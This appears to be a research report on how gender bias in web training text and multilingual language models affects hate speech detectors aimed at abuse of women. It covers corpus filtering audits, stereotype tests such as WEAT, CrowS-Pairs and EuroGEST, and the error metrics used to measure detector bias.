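# Gender bias in pretrained multilingual language models and the detection of hate speech against women

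## How hate speech detectors are built and how they can fail women

A hate speech detector is a system that automatically sorts text into hateful and harmless. Social media platforms use detectors to choose which posts to remove or send to a human reviewer, and researchers use them to measure abuse in collections of text too large to read. Most current detectors are built on a language model, a neural network trained to predict words in enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web and often in dozens of languages.

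Web text contains stereotypes about women and plenty of open abuse of them. A model trained on such text might fail to flag hostility towards women because it is so common in the training data. The same model might also make the opposite error and flag harmless text containing words such as "woman" or "feminist", because those words often appear near insults.

### What counts as hate speech against women

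Hate speech against women is text that attacks, demeans or threatens women for being women. "Women can't referee and should stay in the kitchen" is an example because it attacks women as a group, whereas "That referee is useless, sack her" insults one woman.

Few datasets use the label "hate speech against women". Most mark misogyny, sexism or gender-based violence, and researchers disagree about how these categories differ. *Divided by discipline* (2024), a review of research on measuring online sexism and misogyny, starts from a distinction by the philosopher Kate Manne. In her account, sexism justifies patriarchal norms, largely by appeal to supposedly natural differences between men and women, while misogyny enforces those norms. So the claim that "women are too emotional to lead" is sexist, while repeated threats against a woman running for office are misogynistic. The review also cites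 Richardson-Self, who argues that sexist speech can oppress without overt violence, whereas misogynistic speech often has the key features of hate speech.

Dataset builders don't always keep to this distinction. *BiaSWE* (2025), a Swedish dataset with expert labels, defines misogyny as a form of sexism that includes celebrating traditional gender roles and believing that equality has gone too far. Manne would probably classify much of that as sexism. A misogyny detector trained on this dataset therefore learns a wider concept than its name suggests.

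Technology-facilitated gender-based violence is a still broader label. UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, applies its version of the term to any act that uses digital tools and causes, or is likely to cause, physical, psychological, economic or other harm to women and girls. This includes stalking, deepfake images and doxing, which means publishing someone's personal details. A post that gives a woman's home address may contain no hostile words. In *ALTO*, Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) turned the concept into labels for text in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. Their annotators found some cases hard to label, such as posts that insult a man with a slur for women. The team decided that such a post is gendered but usually not gender-based violence, since it does not directly target a minoritised gender. Another team could reasonably decide otherwise,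 which would change a detector's score.

Many widely used tools measure toxicity rather than hate speech. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that toxicity is related to hate speech but distinct from it, because hate speech targets people for a protected characteristic such as gender. Swearing at a slow computer, for example, may be toxic without being hateful. These tools may well also give a low toxicity score to a polite essay arguing that women are inferior, even though the essay is hateful.

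### How common the abuse is

Surveys of women find high but widely varying rates of online abuse. UN Women reported in November 2025 that between 16% and 58% of women have experienced technology-facilitated violence, a range that Zhang and colleagues trace to a 2021 source. In the United Kingdom, the charity Refuge and the coalition End Violence Against Women surveyed 2,000 women aged 16 and over. Among those aged 16 to 24, 47% had experienced some form of online violence, according to Tech Times UK's *'I Felt Violated and Unsafe'* (2026). In the United States, 27% of 10,000 women surveyed in January 2026 had experienced online abuse, according to Zonta USA's *More than One in Four American Women Have Experienced Online Abuse*. The National Organization for Women ran that survey with Incogni, a data privacy company with a commercial interest in the subject.

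The abuse also changes what women say. Nearly half of the women journalists in UN Women's *Tipping point* (2026) reported censoring themselves on social media because of online violence, and 22% reported doing so in their work.

These surveys count experiences, including stolen images and stalking that no text detector could find. They don't measure the share of posts that are hateful, which is small. *HateDay* (2024) drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day in September 2022, across eight languages and four countries, so that researchers could study hate speech at its natural frequency. In representative samples of this kind, gender is the second most common category of target, after race, ethnicity or national origin, according to *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026). Yet Zhang and colleagues found only 17 instances of gender-based violence among 45,000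 HateDay items from Kenya, or about one in 2,600. Abuse can be a common experience even when hateful posts are rare, because people read many posts and abusers often concentrate on particular women. The rarity makes detection much harder, for arithmetical reasons explained below.

### From web text to a detector

Construction begins with pretraining. Engineers collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then practises prediction. Encoder models such as BERT fill in words that the engineers have hidden, using the text on both sides, while generative models such as those behind ChatGPT predict the next token from what precedes it. In both cases training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce a loss:

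L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(token | context)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, and the loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually occur. The model learns what "woman" means only from which words appear in which contexts. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" more often than "he" does, giving "she" a higher probability reduces the loss, and the association ends up in the parameters. The model learns associations between insults and the words around them in the same way.

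A multilingual model does this for many languages at once. Two standard examples are mBERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, and XLM-R, which Facebook trained on web text in 100. Such a model has one vocabulary of word pieces for all its languages and one stack of layers through which every sentence passes. Its loss is a weighted sum:

L(θ) = Σ_ℓ a_ℓ L_ℓ(θ)

where L_ℓ is the loss on language ℓ and a_ℓ is that language's share of the training. The important detail is that θ carries no ℓ. An English sentence and a Swahili sentence run through the same numbers, so an adjustment that improves prediction in English also changes how the model handles Swahili. Sharing encourages the model to represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, whatever their language, and this makes cross-lingual transfer possible: engineers can train a detector on labelled English posts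 and use it on Spanish ones. Languages with little text of their own gain from this. But a stereotype picked up from English text could travel along the same route, and a word's local meaning could get lost among a hundred languages competing for the same parameters.

A pretrained model does not yet sort posts. Fine-tuning is one way to make it do so. Engineers add a small layer that converts the model's internal representation of a post, h(x), into a score between 0 and 1:

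score(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b)

The function σ maps any number to a score between 0 and 1. Training on posts that people have labelled hateful or harmless sets w and b, and usually also adjusts the pretrained parameters. Someone then picks a threshold, and the detector flags every post that scores above it.

Prompting requires no extra training. The operator gives a large language model a definition of hate speech and a post, and asks whether the post fits the definition. If the policy changes, the operator can rewrite the definition, whereas a fine-tuned classifier would need new labelled data. This explains much of prompting's appeal for platforms.

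### Where gender bias can enter

Gender bias can first enter a detector through the web text used to pretrain its language model. Stańczak (2023), in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, argues that gender bias passes from source data into language models, which may then reproduce or amplify it. Researchers call gender bias in the pretrained model intrinsic bias, and differences between groups in the finished detector's errors downstream bias. They disagree about how much intrinsic bias carries over into downstream bias, a process called bias transfer.

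Cleaning the web text can also introduce bias. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers in which researchers used Jigsaw's toxicity tool to filter training text for language models. In its own early tests, Jigsaw had found that the tool scored "I am a gay man" as toxic only because it names an identity. Such a filter removes harmless talk about a group along with the abuse, so the next model is trained on text that mentions the group in a narrower range of contexts.

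The next step is to collect labelled data. Harmful posts make up no more than about 3% of tweets, according to *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022), so dataset builders often search by keyword to find enough of them. The detector may then learn to recognise the keyword instead of the hostility. For example, if nearly every training post containing "feminist" attacks feminists, the detector treats the word itself as evidence of hate, which raises the score of even an announcement for a feminist book club. The datasets also cover languages unevenly. By a count that Zhang and colleagues cite, English accounts for 41.3% of the available datasets on gender-based violence, and Spanish and Arabic for 12.7% each.

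Detectors also depend on the annotators who label their training data. Zhang and colleagues recruited women from the regions concerned and trained them with worked examples, but agreement was still only moderate. On whether a post was gendered, it ranged from 0.40 in Arabic to 0.66 in French, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An expert settled the disputes. Fine-tuning treats each final label as fact, so the detector learns to repeat the annotators' oversights.

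Prompted systems need no labelled training set for the task, but they can miss abuse that the prompt doesn't cover. If the policy in the prompt lists slurs and threats but omits condescension, the system will probably not flag condescension. The model can also only interpret a word like "demeaning" using what it learned from earlier training, which includes web text.

### Detectors in use in 2026

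Perspective API, the Jigsaw service behind the toxicity scores described above, was the default tool for most of the past decade. It is free, covers 18 languages and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day, some from the comment pages of the New York Times. Hartmann and colleagues counted 241 papers that use or study it. Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December as its last day. Jigsaw accepted access requests only until February and offers no direct help with switching to another tool.

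The systems that Zhang and colleagues compared are fairly representative of what else researchers use. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard is a prompted model in two sizes. Learning from the Worst, a classifier from 2021, was trained only on English, so the team gave it machine translations. They also fine-tuned smaller encoder models. On the new data, the OpenAI models generally did best among the ready-made systems, but the fine-tuned encoders beat them in all three languages with at most a few thousand training posts per language.

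Among platforms, Meta has made the fastest publicly visible move to AI moderation. In March, Meta (2026) announced that "more advanced AI systems" would take over much of its content enforcement during the next few years. These systems would work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages previously. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the tools Meta was testing are based on large language models. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that AI handled about half of Meta's content review by June, with a target of 90% by the end of the year. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), based on the same Financial Times story, reports that the target applies only to specific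 content formats.

How well this works for women is unclear. According to Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave up. Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Those figures are averages over violating content in general. The early results in the March announcement covered areas such as scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, but included no figure for any kind of hate speech. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions and has had confidential early access to the new system, lists inherent bias and trouble with sarcasm and coded language among the known risks of such systems in *Respecting Human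 Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026).

### Three kinds of harm

When a detector misses abuse of women, the women targeted are harmed. Detectors are most likely to miss covert abuse. On the Levantine Arabic posts in ALTO, the larger OpenAI model missed 35% of derogatory posts and 50% of those expressing animosity, which is often less direct.

A detector can also flag harmless posts about women. On the African French posts, the same model flagged 54% of the harmless posts with gendered content, most of which concern women or girls, and just 3% of the harmless posts without it. The 54% doesn't estimate the rate on a live platform, because Zhang and colleagues gathered their posts through keyword searches and reports from the public, which turn up difficult cases. Still, general over-caution can't easily explain the gap between 54% and 3%. Something about gendered language made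 the model more likely to flag a harmless post.

Finally, a detector can wrongly flag posts written by women. This harm depends on who wrote the post, whatever its subject, though the two overlap when women talk about how people treat them. Someone who quotes an abusive message to condemn it repeats the abuser's words, and a group may use a slur about itself jokingly or with pride. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective labelled such counterspeech as hateful and in which reclaimed slurs drew too much moderation. Fine-tuned detectors also flagged a French post in ALTO whose writer says that a man took her for "une go facile", African French slang for a promiscuous girl, and that he only hurt himself by it. To measure this harm across a whole platform, researchers need to know each author's gender, which privacy rules often keep out of datasets. Zhang's team, for example,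 replaced all user names with a placeholder.

### Measuring the errors

Every post ends up in one of four boxes. A hateful post is a true positive (TP) if the detector flags it and a false negative (FN) if the detector misses it. A harmless post is a false positive (FP) if the detector flags it and a true negative (TN) otherwise. The usual measures follow from these counts:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of hateful posts that the detector catches.
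- False-negative rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall, the share of hateful posts that it misses.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless posts that it flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged posts that really are hateful.

Many papers also report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 is useful for ranking systems but can hide whether a detector more often misses hate speech or flags harmless text.

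For bias, the quantity of interest is a gap between groups:

- False-negative gap = false-negative rate for women − false-negative rate for the comparison group.
- False-positive gap = false-positive rate for women − false-positive rate for the comparison group.

Suppose a test contains 200 hateful posts about women and 200 about another group, and the detector catches 150 of the posts about women and 170 of the others. Its recall is 75% for women and 85% for the other group. It misses 50 posts about women and 30 about the other group, so its false-negative rates are 25% and 15%, a gap of ten percentage points.

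Some of that gap could be due to chance. The standard error of the difference is √(0.75 × 0.25/200 + 0.85 × 0.15/200), or about 4 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 18 points. With a quarter as many posts, the interval would be twice as wide and would include zero. Real tests are often that small once researchers divide the abuse into types. The Arabic animosity figure above, for example, is based on 32 posts. Even when the interval excludes zero, the gap could have more than one explanation, since the hateful posts about women may have been subtler than the rest. Some researchers therefore use an identity swap, changing only the group that a sentence names.

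Lowering a detector's threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless posts, and changing the model can have a similar effect. On African French, the multilingual model that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned had a recall of 88%, compared with 79% for its French-only counterpart, but it flagged 79% of harmless gendered posts, compared with 45%. Judged by recall alone, the multilingual model would have looked like a clear improvement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that multilingual pretraining may have made it less sensitive to language-specific nuance.

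Precision brings back the rarity of hateful posts. Take 10,000 posts of which 100 are hateful, and a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. It catches 80 of the hateful posts and misses 20. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which makes 495. Of 575 flagged posts, then, 80 are hateful, and precision is 14%. In general, with p for the share of posts that are hateful, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate:

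precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

If half of the 10,000 posts had been hateful, the same detector would have had a precision of 94%. Many test sets contain a far higher share of abuse than a platform does, so results on them make the detector look more precise than it would be on the platform.

Measured results show the same drop. The larger OpenAI model had a precision of 89% on ALTO's Arabic posts, of which about 44% were abusive, and 37% on older Arabic datasets, where the share was 13%. The two collections also differ in their sources and labels, so the rarity of abuse may not explain the whole drop. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which precision averaged 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on realistic ones. At 9.4%, more than nine in ten flagged posts are harmless. A platform that removes flagged posts automatically can hardly accept so many false alarms, but if it raises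 the threshold to reduce them, it will miss more of the abuse.

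## Measurements of gender bias in web text and in multilingual models

A language model learns its associations from its training text, so researchers have looked for gender bias in both the text and the model. Some count abuse and mentions of women in pretraining collections. Others test pretrained models for stereotypes before anyone turns them into hate speech detectors.

### Hateful and sexual pages in Common Crawl

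Most large pretraining collections draw on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages in many languages. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) made an early estimate of how much abuse it contains. They sampled 1% of the files in the late 2020 release, filtered the pages by language, and ran three hate speech detectors on the remaining 5.8 million. A BERT model fine-tuned on social media posts flagged 5.2% of the pages, and an older statistical classifier flagged 4.0%. The third detector, a list of hateful terms, flagged pages with at least three matches, which made up 6.4% of the sample.

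These totals are similar, but the detectors flagged different kinds of pages. The word list found racial slurs, while the statistical classifier also picked up debates about racial supremacy. Many of the BERT model's hits were pornographic pages that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. Luccioni and Viviano did not sort the hateful pages by target, so they give no estimate for hate speech against women. It would be hard to get one with their method anyway, because a detector that tends to miss misogyny would undercount it.

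Pornography makes up a smaller share. About 2.4% of the pages contained at least one term from a list drawn from adult websites, and 0.7% contained ten or more. Luccioni and Viviano cite research on how common sexual violence against women is on such sites. A model could learn degrading ways of describing women from these pages even if no detector would label the pages hateful.

Developers often clean web text by keeping pages that resemble Wikipedia. Luccioni and Viviano scored each page by how well a model of high-quality text could predict it, then compared the best third of pages with the worst third. Pages with ten or more sexual terms made up 0.08% of the best third and 1.98% of the worst. The difference was much smaller for hate speech, which gets through this kind of filter when it is well written. The BERT detector flagged 5.8% of the best third and 5.7% of the worst, and the statistical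 classifier flagged 3.5% and 5.1%.

### How often the text mentions women

A text collection can also have a gender imbalance without being abusive. In *The GENDER-GAP Pipeline*, Muller, Alastruey and colleagues (2023) wrote lists of gendered nouns for 55 languages, limited to words for people and relatives such as "woman", "man", "mother" and "father". They counted the matches in 100,000 Common Crawl documents per language and divided them by the total number of words.

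In English, feminine and masculine nouns from the list are almost equally common (0.120% and 0.115% of words). In Spanish, masculine nouns are twice as common as feminine ones (0.255% against 0.122%), and the ratio in Swedish is about the same. In German and Hindi, feminine nouns are more common. The average over all languages is 0.260% masculine and 0.212% feminine, but a few languages with very large gaps, such as Mongolian, skew it towards masculine nouns. Feminine nouns are more common in about half of the languages.

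Muller and colleagues warn against comparing these figures across languages. The Spanish word "padres" can mean "fathers" or "parents", so a page about parents can count as a page about men. The Vietnamese word "ba" means both "father" and "three". Some of the masculine lead in Spanish therefore comes from its grammar, but the counts can't show how much.

Counting named people gives a very different picture of English. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) looked up the people named in five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from the August 2024 release of Common Crawl. By their count, only 21% of the mentions were of women. Their method recognises only people who have a Wikipedia page, and under 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, according to a figure cited by Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) in *How Far Can Bias Go?*. So the share of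 women among all people named on the web could well be higher.

Thaler and colleagues searched Dolma, an English collection of about three trillion tokens, for 220 occupations and counted the gendered words that appeared in the same sentence as each one. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words. Most of those were in care, housework or support services, and "homemaker" had the highest female share, at 85%.

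### What the filters remove

Filters meant to remove harmful text change this balance again. The best-documented case is C4, an English collection whose makers deleted every page containing any word on a blocklist. The list includes "sex", and its compilers wrote it to keep embarrassing words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an audit of the deleted pages, reports that only 31% of a sample of 100,000 fell into largely sexual clusters. Other clusters concerned science, medicine, health and law. The blocklist also removed 42% of pages in African American English, compared with 6% in White-aligned English. The audit gives no separate result for women, but a blocklist like this probably deletes many factual pages about sexual health or rape law.

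Stranisci and Hardmeier measured the effect on women directly. They applied seven filters to their English samples and compared the losses for four groups of named people. The figures for Western women and men were as follows:

| Filter | Removed for women | Removed for men |
|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% |
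| profanity-check classifier | 0.89% | 0.21% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% |
| Similarity to WebText (pages popular on Reddit) | 33.1% | 44.6% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most. That holds for the harm-reduction filters (word lists and toxicity classifiers), although the gap is tiny for Perspective. The quality filters have the opposite effect and remove far more text. By these figures, the C4 word list would lower women's share of the named people from 21.5% to 21.2%, whereas the WebText filter would raise it to 24.7%. The harm-reduction filters therefore have little effect on how often the text mentions women, but they could still greatly change the kinds of text that mention them. This report later covers experiments that test whether this helps or hurts a detector.

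Multilingual collections need filters that work in many languages. For one such collection, OSCAR, *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) used a list of about 3.7 million adult websites and pages, which schools also use to block websites. The list doesn't depend on vocabulary because it matches addresses, but it only catches sites that its maintainers know about.

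Outsiders can't check most current models in this way, because developers seldom release their training text. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports and found no mention of filtering harmful pretraining text in the reports for GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 or Grok-2. Their own audit is the most recent of those described here and covers only English. None of these audits counts abuse of women in the multilingual text used to train a current model.

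### How closely models follow their text

Researchers can compare OLMo, a family of English models from the Allen Institute for AI, with its complete training data, Dolma, which is possible for few other models. Thaler and colleagues had the first version, OLMo 7B, continue sentences such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ..." and counted the gendered words in its continuations. For each occupation, the share of women in the continuations closely followed the share in Dolma but was slightly lower on average, so the model exaggerated the text's imbalance a little. Versions trained further on instructions wrote about women more often but still placed women and men in stereotypical jobs.

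The balance has since changed. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked the newer OLMo 3 to write short stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the workers' gender. The base model already made workers female more often than US labour statistics would suggest in nearly all of the 84 occupations that the team first checked. Each later stage of training made female characters more common, although the occupational stereotypes remained. After the last stage, the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those of the base model. If the base model wrote about a woman in half of its stories, that would mean a woman in 76% of stories after the last stage.

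The instruction data contained only 7.7% more female than male words, which Gadhia and colleagues consider too little to explain the shift. Word counts in the training text are evidently a poor guide to how a fully trained model will behave. The results also show that a model can write about women more often without stereotyping them any less, so tests need to measure stereotyped associations directly.

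### A word-association test

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures associations between groups of words inside a model by comparing their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words. It measures the similarity of two embeddings by their cosine, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

A tester chooses two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female words, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as career and family words. For each target word w, the test computes:

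s(w, A, B) = mean cosine of w with A − mean cosine of w with B

A positive score means that w is closer to the career words. The test then compares the two groups:

S = Σ s(x, A, B) over X − Σ s(y, A, B) over Y

Here is a small invented example:

| Word | Mean cosine with career words | Mean cosine with family words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.40 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| he | 0.36 | 0.30 | +0.06 |
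| woman | 0.30 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| she | 0.32 | 0.36 | −0.04 |

The male scores add up to 0.16 and the female scores to −0.12, so S is 0.28. Papers usually report an effect size, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. In this example, the effect size is (0.08 + 0.06) / 0.073, or about 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. A score of zero would mean the male and female words were equally associated with careers.

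Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, cite research showing that WEAT scores depend on the word lists and on how common the words are in the training text. Translating the lists makes both problems worse.

### Why translated word lists mislead

In languages with grammatical gender, nouns of the same gender tend to have similar embeddings, whatever they mean. Articles and adjectives agree with the noun, so feminine nouns often appear next to the same feminine forms as words such as "mujer" (woman).

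Grammatical gender is a problem for the Spanish version of WEAT, a quite literal translation from English. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues noticed that nearly all its nouns for both science and art are feminine, including "ciencia" (science), "geometría" (geometry), "escultura" (sculpture) and "novela" (novel). Female words will therefore be close to both lists for purely grammatical reasons.

The effect cancels out only if the two lists have the same share of feminine nouns. Suppose sharing a grammatical gender adds 0.10 to the cosine between two words, and 90% of the science nouns but only 70% of the art nouns are feminine. Female words then gain 0.09 on science and 0.07 on art, while male words gain 0.01 on science and 0.03 on art. Grammar alone would shift the gap between the groups by 0.04 toward associating women with science, enough to cancel out a real stereotype of the same size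 in the opposite direction.

To avoid this, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced many of the nouns with adjectives that have masculine and feminine forms, such as "científico" and "científica" (scientific), and included both. They also dropped names such as "Amy", which in Spanish is rare and suggests a higher social class. Their new test measures the stereotype better but is no longer the same as the English one.

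### Sentence-pair tests

Many newer tests use whole sentences. CrowS-Pairs, an English collection from 2020, contains pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Women are bad drivers" and "Men are bad drivers". The tester checks which sentence the model scores as more likely.

With a model like BERT, the tester hides each shared word in turn and records the probability that the model gives to the correct word:

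score(sentence) = Σ log P(shared word | rest of the sentence)

If "bad" has a probability of 4% after "Women are" and 2% after "Men are", and each of the other shared words has the same probability in both sentences, the sentence about women gets the higher score and the pair counts as stereotypical. The final result is the percentage of pairs that count as stereotypical, and 50% means no overall preference. The score excludes the words "women" and "men" because the more common word would otherwise have an advantage.

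CrowS-Pairs has serious problems, however. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2021 review of CrowS-Pairs and similar collections judged at most 6% of their items valid. Some items contained errors, and others did not make clear which stereotype they tested. Translation adds another difficulty, because changing the gender of a French sentence can change so many word endings that the two versions are practically different sentences, as *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) explains.

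Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025) built *EuroGEST*, the widest of the recent tests, by using Google Translate to extend an existing set of English sentences about 16 stereotypes to 29 other European languages. In Slovak, for example, "I am emotional" has a masculine form ("Som emotívny") and a feminine one ("Som emotívna"), which make a pair. If a sentence has no gendered form, the team adds "he said" or "she said", or "the man said" and "the woman said". Professional translators agreed with the gender labels on 96% of the sentences they checked.

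The test computes ℓ, the average log-probability per token, for each version and turns the difference into a score between 0 and 1:

r = σ(ℓ_masculine − ℓ_feminine)

If ℓ is −2.0 for the masculine version and −2.2 for the feminine one, r is 0.55, a slight preference for the masculine. But models often favour masculine forms in general, because those forms are more common in the training text. Rowe and colleagues therefore divide the average r for masculine stereotypes by the average r for feminine ones. If those averages are 0.55 and 0.45, the ratio is 1.22. A ratio above 1 means that the model prefers masculine forms more strongly where the stereotype is masculine.

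Rowe and colleagues tested 24 generative models from six families and found stereotyping in all of them. The strongest associations were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are strong, tough, professional leaders. The ratio rose with model size in every family, probably because larger models learn all kinds of patterns better, including stereotypes. Training on instructions didn't reliably lower it and sometimes raised it.

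EuroGEST does not cover encoder models such as XLM-R, which many fine-tuned detectors use. An earlier study by Pikuliak and colleagues, who wrote the original English sentences, found similar stereotypes in encoder models, though in fewer languages.

For hate speech, the content of these stereotypes may matter more than their strength. Most of the strongest stereotypes about women are flattering, at least on the surface, and the models showed little or no stereotyping on the "women are weak" sentences in most languages. They associated sentences about sexuality with women, although the test classes this as a male stereotype. Rowe and colleagues suggest that this reflects how often writers sexualise women. A detector might therefore treat sexualised language about women as normal, but EuroGEST doesn't test this.

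### Prompted stereotype tests

Testers can also put a task to a chat model directly. Liang and Mahmoud (2025), in *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, used a prompted version of WEAT that gives the model a mixed list of words and two names, such as Julia and Ben, and tells it to assign each word to one of the names. The score is:

bias = (share of Julia's words that are stereotypically female) + (share of Ben's words that are stereotypically male) − 1

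Suppose the list has seven words about weddings and seven about offices. If the model assigns six wedding words and one office word to Julia, and the rest to Ben, the score is 6/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.71. A fully stereotypical split scores 1, and an even mixture scores 0.

Liang and Mahmoud also gave GPT-4 questions from BBQ, a test in which a short story mentions two people and the model must say which of them did something. In the ambiguous version, the story doesn't contain the answer, so the right response is "unknown". They used DeepL to translate the questions from English into four other languages. Each language had at most 100 questions on gender, so small differences between the languages' scores could easily be due to chance.

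Gnadt and colleagues made a more careful German version of BBQ. They dropped 13 templates because they could not avoid gendered wording in them, and another 14 because those templates concerned other biases. All eight models they tested leaned towards stereotypical answers. Even asking a model to describe a person is awkward in German, because the two obvious neutral words, "die Person" and "der Mensch", are grammatically feminine and masculine respectively, and the choice between them can influence the gender of the person described.

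Persian has no gendered pronouns, so Kalhor and Bahrak (2025), in *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, measured gender bias by the names that models chose. They asked four models to name, for example, a friend who works as an engineer or a character who likes green, and repeated each of 96 prompts 100 times in Persian and in English. For engineering and technology, Gemini 2.0 Flash suggested no female names in Persian. Kalhor and Bahrak cite a UNESCO figure that women make up about 70% of Iran's engineering and science graduates, so the model seems to have reproduced a Western stereotype.

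Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) compared gender bias in models and people in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*. They told six models to act as an interviewer who had just hired someone and to fill in a 100-item personality questionnaire about the new employee, given only the person's sex. They did this 400 times for each sex in English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese. They measured bias with Cohen's d, the difference between the average ratings of women and men divided by the typical spread of ratings.

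Women in South Korea rate themselves higher on emotionality than men do, with a d of 0.41. In the United States, the figure is 0.98. In Korean, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a d of 2.04, five times the figure for South Koreans, while HyperCLOVA X, a Korean model, produced only 0.16. Comparisons between people and models are limited because the people described themselves, while the models described an imaginary stranger. Repeated answers from one model may also vary less than answers from thousands of different people, which would make d larger. The differences between models are more informative because all six did the same task.

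The most recent audit, *From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026), uses Reddit posts instead of translated sentences. Its 12,000 posts contain stereotypes about gender, race or religion, with 1,000 per category in each of English, Spanish, French and German. Six models from 2023 and 2024 filled in blanks in each post ten times, choosing between a stereotypical and a counter-stereotypical option. In the Spanish sentence "____ trabaja como ____ en una empresa de tecnología" (____ works as ____ at a technology company), the choices were "Él/ingeniero" and "Ella/ingeniera". Both are grammatical, so gender agreement doesn't favor either option.

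Sun's score is hard to interpret, however. If X is the number of stereotypical choices out of ten, the score is |X − 5| / 5, so ten stereotypical choices and ten counter-stereotypical ones both score 1. Random choices would score 0.246 on average, because they usually don't split evenly. The average gender scores were 0.247 in English, 0.250 in French, 0.285 in German and 0.310 in Spanish. The English and French averages are therefore almost what random choices would produce, and the higher Spanish score doesn't show which way the models leaned.

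### Why the audits disagree about languages

These audits don't agree on which languages have the most gender bias:

| Audit | Languages | Where the gender score is highest |
|---|---|---|
| Rowe and colleagues | 30 European languages | Generally, languages that the model officially supports |
| Liang and Mahmoud | Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Spanish | Arabic (ambiguous BBQ questions) |
| Kalhor and Bahrak | English, Persian | English for three models, Persian for Gemini |
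| Choi and colleagues | Chinese, English, Japanese, Korean | Korean for Claude, English for GPT and Gemini, Japanese for DeepSeek and Syn-Pro, Chinese for HyperCLOVA X |
| Sun | English, French, German, Spanish | Spanish |

Some of the disagreement comes from how bias is scored. Kalhor and Bahrak conclude that gender disparities are greater in Persian, yet their index is higher in English for every model except Gemini. The index is the average of |2p − 1|, where p is the share of female names, so an excess of women raises it as much as an equal excess of men. For example, a model that suggests 10% female names in Persian scores 0.80, and one that suggests 95% in English scores 0.90. English is therefore worse by this measure of departure from an even split, although Persian is worse if the concern is that women are missing.

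A low stereotyping score can also mean that a model is bad at the language. If a model performs poorly in Maltese, its choices between masculine and feminine sentences will be close to random, and it will appear unbiased. This could explain why Rowe and colleagues found more stereotyping in languages that a model officially supports. As models improve in smaller languages, their scores there may well rise.

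The language of a test is also hard to separate from its content. In Sun's data, the average gender score was 0.294 for posts from Australian forums and 0.200 for posts from Canadian ones. That gap within English is larger than the gap between English and Spanish. Translated tests keep the content more constant, but their stereotypes are mostly American, and people elsewhere may hold different ones. Choi and colleagues used nearly identical questionnaires in all four languages and still found that the items with the largest gender differences varied by language.

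Many languages have few or no bias tests to compare. Gamboa and colleagues reviewed 106 papers on bias in multilingual and non-English models and counted 376 single-language tests in 67 languages. Chinese had 30 tests and Spanish had 28. Of the 35 most widely spoken languages, nine had fewer than five tests, including Swahili and Persian, and another five, including Hausa and Javanese, had none.

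### From stereotypes to detection

There is strong evidence that multilingual models contain gender stereotypes, since different tests find them in many models and languages, but only weak evidence that those stereotypes are worse in any particular language.

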